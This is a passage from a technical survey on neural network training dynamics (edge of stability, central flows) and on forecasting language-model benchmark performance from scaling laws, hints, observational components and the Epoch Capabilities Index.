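Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, y grows steadily. Once y is positive, the swings grow too. For example, at η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and a sharpness of 210 makes each swing 10 per cent larger than the last. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. It drops below the limit, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again. A change of variables turns these equations into the ones ecologists use for predators and prey.

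The two-weight network from the start of the report shows the correction. Its output is a·w and the target output is 2. At a = 2 and w = ½, its sharpness is 4. Gradient flow keeps a² − w² at 3.75 and would end with a sharpness of 5.48. But at η = 0.4 the limit is 5, so gradient descent cannot settle there. Each gradient descent step multiplies a² − w² by 1 − η²(a·w − 2)², which approaches 1 as the steps become infinitely small. The output goes from 1 to 2.86, 0.95, 2.53 and 1.47. Each step taken while the output differs from 2 shrinks a² − w², which lowers the sharpness at which training can end. The network settles at an output of 2 with a sharpness of about 4.5, and with different weights from those that gradient flow predicts. The loss is then zero, so training stops and the sharpness does not rise back to the limit.

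Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive, so they explain why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises. They also assume that the curvature reaches the limit in only one direction. In real networks it often does so in several, and the oscillations along these directions interact in complex and often chaotic ways.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on predicting each swing and asked only for the average path. Averaged over time, x is zero but x² is not. Call its average σ². The expansion above then gives a smooth flow with a penalty on sharpness:

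dθ/dt = −η·[∇L(θ) + ½σ²·∇S(θ)].

Under the central flow, the sharpness changes at a rate of η·(α − ½σ²β). Experiments show that the sharpness stays at 2/η on average, so σ² can be found by setting this rate to zero rather than by fitting to data. The result is σ² = 2α/β, which is also the balance point of the predator–prey cycle. If ordinary descent would lower the sharpness by itself, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

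When the curvature reaches 2/η in several directions, a covariance matrix replaces the single variance σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no curvature may exceed 2/η, the swings must lie in the directions where the curvature equals 2/η, and no direction may have a negative variance.

The learning rate now has two effects: it sets the speed of training, and it confines training to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The theory also explains the jagged loss curve. The loss along the central flow never rises, but the weights swing around that flow in a valley of curvature 2/η, and swings of variance σ² add ½·(2/η)·σ² = σ²/η to the average loss.

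Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for gradient descent and for two versions of RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam is RMSProp with momentum. In the simpler version of RMSProp, which has one step size for all weights, the swings keep the actual step size at 2/S on average, the largest stable value. The chosen learning rate then affects only the strength of the penalty on sharpness. A higher learning rate often slows progress at first, but it moves the network into flatter regions where the optimiser can take larger steps.

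This description is coarse only in time. It discards the swings but keeps every weight, unlike the description that replaced 720 parameters with 15 averages. For plain gradient descent, the time-averaged description is closed, because the current averaged weights determine σ² and how they change from then on.

### How closely the flow matches real training

Cohen and colleagues ran each optimiser and its central flow from the same starting weights, using six kinds of network, including a transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The optimiser's weights generally stayed close to the central flow but moved further and further from the uncorrected flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the swings, even where the swings looked erratic.

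A second team, Regis and Chewi (2026), later measured the improvement in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. They trained three networks with about 31,000 to 157,000 parameters on 5,000 images. Under gradient descent, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than gradient flow did. The error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit and doubled when a third did, but the central flow kept its tenfold advantage. They also derived central flows for momentum methods, including Adam and AdamW, which tracked training better than the uncorrected flows.

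The central flow holds the sharpness at the limit, so it leaves out the cycles in which the sharpness rises above the limit and falls below it. Regis and Chewi's rod flow averages over the alternation from one step to the next but keeps the slower growth and decay of the swings. It was three to four times closer to the real path than the next-best flow on two of the three networks, and slightly worse than the central flow on the third. When two directions were at the limit, averaging the rod flow's swings over 250 steps gave nearly the same variances as the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes another model that reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness.

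The central flow becomes less accurate at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU neurons, whose response has a kink. It is also usually less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. Computing it requires third derivatives of the loss, which is feasible only for small networks, so it helps explain training but takes too much computation to be a quick way to predict it.

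### Small batches and language models

In practice, networks are trained on small random batches, and the sharpness often stays below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, settles at 2/η. It is the curvature of the loss on one batch along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the result to training with momentum, where the limit depends on batch size. The paper tests this by changing a run midway. Near the limit, a change that makes training less stable causes a spike in the loss, while a stabilising change does not.

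A central flow is harder to find for training with small batches. Cohen and colleagues are not sure that such training oscillates around any single smooth path.

For Adam, the learning rate limits the sharpness measured after rescaling each weight as the optimiser does. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit as (2/η)·(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 38/η for the common setting β = 0.9. The paper suggests that this high limit may be one reason Adam is so forgiving.

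Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "critical sharpness", which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Computing it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. In small GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the rescaled sharpness stayed at its predicted limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed somewhat below the limit.

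Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. After an early drop, it rose throughout training. This fits the theory, because the learning rate was falling and the limit was therefore rising. However, the result shows only that the curvature increased, not that it stayed at the limit. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar rise in five language models as their learning rates fell. It uses a different substitute for curvature, which is how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to its weights.

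### Why sharpness rises

Progressive sharpening has no agreed explanation. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it is stronger with more data, deeper networks and larger batches. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) connects it to the size of the weights, which shrink early in training and then grow. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) identifies noise that affects some target outputs more than others as a separate cause, present only in small-batch training. Damian and colleagues cite a proof that sharpness rises in a two-layer network, but in their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues still call progressive sharpening theoretically unexplained.

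### Curvature and what a network learns

Many researchers have hoped that flat solutions would also work better on new data. The evidence is mixed. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) cites a 2020 comparison in which measures based on sharpness were the best predictors of performance on new data, but also a 2017 demonstration that good solutions can be arbitrarily sharp. In the two-weight network, for example, the weights a = w = √2 and the weights a = 10, w = 0.2 both give an output of 2, but the sharpness is 4 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Sharpness alone therefore cannot identify the function a network computes. Central flows have the same limitation because they treat the loss as a black box. They describe how training penalises curvature, but not how the penalty affects what the network learns.

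Kalra and colleagues used the curvature of the loss to predict a good mixture of mathematics and general web text for training OLMo-2 further. They measured how large a step on such a mixture could be without raising the loss on other material. The measurements suggested that about 70 per cent general text would allow the largest safe step. The researchers then trained the model on various mixtures for a billion tokens each. Scores on school mathematics problems rose most with little general text and steps beyond the safe size, while scores on a broad knowledge test held up best with steps within it. The best compromise was about 60 per cent general text, close to the prediction. The result comes from one model and two tests, and the curvature predicted a good mixture but not the score on either test.

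## Predicting task performance before the large model is trained

Developers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Each benchmark is a downstream task, usually scored by accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. Developers cannot tell from the loss or its curvature how a model will score. With a reliable forecast of accuracy, a developer could compare training methods on small models alone, and a safety team could estimate the scale at which a model will gain a dangerous ability. These forecasts have improved, but they still fail much more often than forecasts of loss.

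### From compute to loss to accuracy

The most common method has two steps. Engineers first fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict the loss of the large one. This can be the loss on general text or a loss for the task itself, such as the average surprise at the correct answers. They then plot accuracy against loss for models that they have already tested, and fit an S-shaped curve:

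accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(L − L₀))).

Here b is the accuracy from guessing, a + b is the highest accuracy a model can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

Take an invented test with four options per question, so that b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and let k = 8 and L₀ = 0.9. Suppose that the loss on the correct answers falls with compute C as 0.4 + (C/10²⁰)^(−0.15). The two steps then give:

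| Compute (operations) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 26 per cent |
| 10²¹ | 1.11 | 37 per cent |
| 10²² | 0.90 | 62 per cent |
| 10²³ | 0.75 | 82 per cent |
| 10²⁴ | 0.65 | 91 per cent |

A developer who has only trained models using at most 10²⁰ operations sees scores barely above guessing, and very different S-curves fit those scores equally well. In the steep middle of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a larger error in the predicted accuracy. At a loss of 0.9, for example, an error of 0.02 shifts the predicted accuracy by 3 percentage points.

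The second step also assumes that a model's score depends only on its loss. Several studies cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) give this some support. In them, models with the same pretraining loss had similar task scores, even when they differed in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. Meta used the two-step method in 2024 to forecast how the largest Llama 3 model would do on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low. For the second step, Meta also used its older, larger Llama 2 models, so the S-curve did not depend on small models alone.

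### How a marking rule can create a jump

Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors at different tokens are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token, which is a smooth power law.

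| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20 per cent | 0.00001 per cent |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |

The models improved at the same rate throughout, but on a test with 100 problems, the three smallest would solve about 0, 0 and 2. Someone who saw only those scores would probably conclude that the models could not do the task, and would be surprised by the next two results.

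The jump disappears if we plot the logarithm of the accuracy instead. The negative natural logarithms of the accuracies in the last column are 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which again follow a power law. In practice, nobody can measure the first value, because a model that succeeds once in nine million attempts will score zero on any test of practical size.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is present in larger models but not in smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3 models that scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their accuracy rose sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried AI safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might then arrive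 without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric often creates the jump, for the reason shown in the ten-token example. More than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps they examined in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. When they scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the same models improved gradually. Larger test sets also showed that the small models were better than chance even under the strict metric. They also produced "emergence" on purpose in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could hide gradual progress.

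Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and that this threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. According to Lourie and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and others describes some improvements as "stubbornly emergent". Zhao's team trained the same small networks many times with different random seeds. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher with one run per size would see a jump.

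The metric explains many of the jumps, but not all. A smooth metric lets a developer see progress earlier, but forecasting still requires a rule for converting that progress into the score that matters. Users usually need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The rule is exact in the ten-token example because the errors are independent, but it may be inaccurate for real answers, where one early mistake often causes several later ones.

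### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores are difficult to predict for a further reason. Evaluators start with the probability the model gives the correct answer among all possible texts. They then compare it with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found that each stage of this calculation weakened the link between compute and the result.

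A multiple-choice score is hard to forecast from the loss on the correct answer because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10 per cent and the best wrong option 5 per cent. A larger model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, and gives them 30 and 35 per cent. The probability of the correct option has tripled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Over a large benchmark, some of these reversals cancel, which may be why an S-curve can still fit the average.

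### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made its best-known forecast of an ability alongside its forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A problem's pass rate is the chance that a program written by the model passes that problem's tests. Engineers fitted the average of −log(pass rate) to a power law in compute, the form that gave a straight line in the ten-token example. They used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded the forecast before GPT-4's training finished.

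The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows a close match between predicted and actual performance on part of one benchmark. The engineers left out the 15 hardest problems, on which small models gave the least information, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where small models succeeded often enough to measure. The report describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The engineers made the forecasts in advance, extrapolating over a thousandfold range of compute.

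The same report includes a task on which a curve fitted to earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance. In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision given the odds. The worked examples in the prompt are misleading because all the good bets in them won and all the bad ones lost. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling, apparently because the larger ones judged the bets by their outcomes. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly.

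### How often the trend is regular

Lourie and colleagues asked how common such irregular cases are. They took the published results of Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of various sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, accuracy y depends on the validation loss x, the loss on held-out text, as

y = a·e^(c·x) + b,

so that a plot of accuracy against e^(c·x) is a straight line and easy to extend. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how their plots behaved. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 per cent, followed a straight line closely. The other 28 fell into five groups:

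- on some tasks, larger models did worse;
- on some, the scores rose and then fell, or the reverse;
- some improved, but with a great deal of noise;
- some showed no trend;
- some stayed low and then broke upward in an S-shape.

The figure of 39 per cent depends on what counts as a close fit, and Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off. They also count S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although the two-step method predicts that shape. A looser criterion would raise the share. Even so, many laboratories use these well-known tasks, and larger models doing worse is a failure by any criterion.

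Their second finding was that seemingly harmless changes altered the trend, starting with the choice of validation text. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two collections of web text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the two kinds of model followed the same curve if the validation text came from C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training collection looked better. Only the text used to measure loss had changed, while the models and their scores stayed the same. A developer who picks training data by this method could therefore pick the wrong collection because of an arbitrary choice of validation text.

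Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, DataDecide, which shared ten of the tasks and some of the training collections. They excluded one shared task because the marking software contained wrong answers. The two projects differed in the models' architecture, the wording of the prompts and the number of answer options, among other things. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy followed a clean trend in DataDecide but rose and fell in Gadre's data. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, accuracy improved in both projects, but the trends differed in shape and noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a visible trend in Gadre's data but none in DataDecide, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the original 46 tasks that showed no trend might also show one over a wider range.

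The study covers only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. They advise checking that a trend exists in one's own set-up before relying on it.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

A more favourable result came out the same year. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q to compute C:

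−log Q = A / C^α.

OpenAI used this form for GPT-4, and the ten-token example also produces it. It gives an S-shaped curve with two constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, OpenAI first subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1.

The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

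Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method on their own data. Accuracy followed the loss closely, and the fits explained more than 95 per cent of the variation, but the forecasts for larger models were off by 4 to 5 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second, as in the four-option example.

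This result can agree with the 39 per cent of Lourie and colleagues because Krajewski and colleagues held almost everything fixed. Their main tests used one training recipe, one mixture of data and 20 tokens per parameter, and the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, leaving no trend for the formula to fit. They say that their claims depend on such choices, and that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They also extrapolated by less than a factor of seven, whereas the forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 covered a factor of a thousand or more.

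An extended formula replaces A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, like the law for final loss but without the floor E. It predicted held-out runs with an average error of 1.8 points, including models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than any model used to fit the formula. Leaving out the floor assumes that a large enough model would get every question right, which cannot be true of benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions. The paper gives a version for such benchmarks that caps accuracy below 100%.

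Other papers add variables or predict a different quantity. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from compute and the amount of relevant text in the prompt, and reports that fits to versions of Llama 2 also held for models spanning three orders of magnitude in training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) models the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average score, which for public models mixes strong and weak post-training recipes.

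### Getting a signal from models that score zero

None of these methods helps if every small model scores close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the test easier with a hint of adjustable strength H, where H = 0 is the original test. One kind of hint shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token.

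Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even for models that scored almost nothing without one. Stronger hints and more compute also had similar effects, so one formula could cover both:

accuracy = max(F, A₀ + (A₁ − A₀)·S(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)), with S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

F is the score of a model that cannot yet do the task, and A₀ and A₁ are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ is an exchange rate between hints and compute. Researchers fit the six constants to small models at every hint strength, then set H = 0 and insert the large model's compute.

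The main test used Delphi, an open series of language models trained by one recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored 2 per cent or less, and the largest scored 25.9 per cent. With a teacher's hints, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the compute. Over several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst prediction was nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12.

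This weakens the claim that sudden jumps in performance can't be predicted from smaller models. But the forecasts concerned models that already existed, and Delphi was the only one of the five families that its developers had trained as a series for this purpose. Noise was also a problem, because the average error rose from 3.3 points, with several training runs at most of Delphi's budgets and two added budgets, to 10.2 points with one run at each original budget. The method requires problems with known worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using it in safety tests to estimate when a dangerous ability will appear, but they have not tried it on any such test.

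### A neural network as the forecaster

If no single formula fits every task, one option is to train a neural network to make the predictions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 19.5 million parameters to continue the accuracy curves of language models. They used 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks for each run. The network receives a run's scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities that the language model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts a range of likely scores for any later point in training.

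After the first 20 per cent of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-curve from loss to accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network correctly picked which of two runs would end with the higher score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the S-curve. The network's error did not rise on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training. It also transferred to models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models with at most 1 billion. The ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

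Most of the network's advantage over the S-curve came from using past scores from the run itself, which the S-curve in this comparison could not do. A version of the network given only those scores achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement, and token probabilities added the remaining 10 per cent. The design included token probabilities on the idea that an average loss discards useful detail, since two models with the same average can predict different tokens well. Adding the average loss to the past scores did not help at all.

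The network has several limitations as an effective theory. It needs the first fifth of the expensive run, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start it. It keeps hundreds of thousands of numbers where the S-curve keeps one, and nobody has yet worked out which patterns in them it relies on. An S-curve's constants show where a score will level off and how steeply it will rise, and a reader can see when the data don't determine them. The network's only warning of failure is a wide range of predictions, and the ranges are reliable only for runs similar to those already checked. All 66 tasks are also classification tasks, where the model picks from given answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that studying what the network has learned might lead to better formulas.

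### Compute curves for reinforcement learning

These forecasts all concern pretraining or already finished models. Much of current models' skill in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In the kind discussed here, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R during such training to an S-curve in compute:

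R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain is reached, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI training processor). Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

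For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A larger model followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings of three repeat runs of one recipe differed by at most 0.015 either way, and the team uses 0.02 as its margin of error. The fitted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything, and dropping the earliest data lowered it to 0.74.

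This forecast covers less improvement than its range of GPU-hours suggests. With the published constants for the large run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the curve completes 93 per cent of its total rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore mainly tested whether the pass rate would level off where predicted.

The fit may be more useful for comparing recipes. Some choices changed the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Small batches scored better at first but levelled off lower, so choosing the batch size with the best score after a short run would have been a mistake. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adopts this distinction between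 ceiling and speed, but treats the equation as an aid to interpreting results, not a universal law. The curve applies only to stable training. One widely used recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran past the length limit.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that estimating the ceiling reliably requires runs long enough to approach it. Most of their runs were too short, so they used a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates part of the S-curve. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of chess games, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted the order of the models' later scores with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the largest.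 Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 stages of pretraining. Within a single domain, then, pretraining loss predicts ability even after reinforcement learning.

Whether the curves carry over from one domain to another is less clear. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on problems like those in training, and saw small-batch runs stall on other benchmarks while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a second copy on mathematics and code. They fitted both the S-curve and the straight line to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

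The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the early steps used for fitting, and both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average. At later steps, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A good fit to the early steps therefore did not show which formula to trust later. Forecasts held up for mathematics benchmarks but were much less reliable for coding and planning. Even the direction of change outside mathematics was hard to predict. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, many of their scores on other subjects moved in opposite directions.

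## Summarising general ability in one or a few numbers

Forecasts of a model's score on a single test mostly apply to one family of models trained by one recipe. Models from different developers cannot be compared by training compute, because some developers get much more ability than others from the same number of operations, and OpenAI never published the compute used for GPT-4. Test scores are available for nearly every model, and a model that scores well in mathematics usually scores well in programming and general knowledge too. Several groups have therefore condensed each model's many scores into one or a few numbers and used them to predict how it will perform on other tasks.

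### Three components in place of eight tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense (three tests), mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual reading. Less than 1 per cent of the scores were missing.

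They then applied principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A model's position along a component is a weighted sum of its scores.

The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in the table, and the first three for about 97 per cent, so three numbers per model preserve almost all the variation in the eight scores. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Two earlier studies of other leaderboards found fairly similar results. David Ilić found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of performance, and Ryan Burnell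 and colleagues found that three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends partly on which models are in the table. Small and large models differ on everything that improves with scale, so this share will be large in a table that mixes them. It would probably be smaller among models of similar size. Scores on some safety benchmarks may also be correlated with this component, in which case a better score may mean only that the model is more capable.

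Ruan and colleagues next connected the components to compute. Within a family f,

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f,

where S is the list of a model's three components, C is its training compute, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90 per cent of the variation within a family. Microsoft's Phi models were unusually able for their compute, probably because the count left out the compute used to generate their training text.

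The score on a new task is an S-curve in the same components:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α))).

The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families, so one fit can use every public model instead of the three to five sizes in a typical family.

### How well the components predict other tests

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included four that Jason Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan's team made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and leaving the mathematics benchmark out of the components. The components predicted where scores would rise much more accurately than compute did, often from models that scored only slightly above chance.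 The team published its formulas in May 2024. In September it checked them against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions on the emergent tasks held up well.

In a second experiment, Ruan and colleagues studied agents, models that take actions over many rounds. They held out the best tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores from the weaker ones. The predictions were accurate, and the programming test carried a large weight in them. However, there were very few held-out models: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

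These predictions use the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so the model has to be trained first. The method therefore mostly predicts results on one test from results on others. This is still useful when a test is expensive to run, or when a researcher wants to know whether a technique will keep working for stronger models. For example, in the fits, writing out the reasoning before the answer helped stronger models much more than weaker ones. Sampling several such answers and taking the most common one helped further, but this extra benefit grew less with ability. Fitting to 12 well-chosen models gave about the same accuracy as fitting to all 47.

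### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs nearly every model to have taken every test. Over several years this becomes impractical, because old models score zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to 100 per cent on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, deal with this by giving each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. Leaving aside the score from guessing, the model's expected score is an S-curve:

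score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(a − d))).

Psychologists use the same kind of formula in item response theory to compare people who sat different exams. Suppose all slopes are 1 and model A scores 88 per cent on an easy test and 27 per cent on a hard one. Model A's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 1 unit below that of the hard one, so the tests are 3 units apart. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 73 per cent, which puts it 1 unit above that test and 2 units above model A. Model B is therefore 4 units above the easy test, and its expected score there is 98 per cent.

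Ho and colleagues fitted about 200 models and 40 benchmarks in this way, which takes about 280 constants. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The highest ability among models rose by about 0.6 units a year, equal to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

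The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale with larger numbers. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. The best score rose about 90 per cent faster from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

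Because the index has no fixed ceiling, it is well suited to testing whether progress is accelerating. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic adopted the method in its risk evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since used it too, and found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

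Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks without improving a model in general. Ruan's first component did not capture about a fifth of the variation among the models in that table, which gives an idea of how much one number misses. Two models with the same index could therefore differ considerably in programming, for instance.

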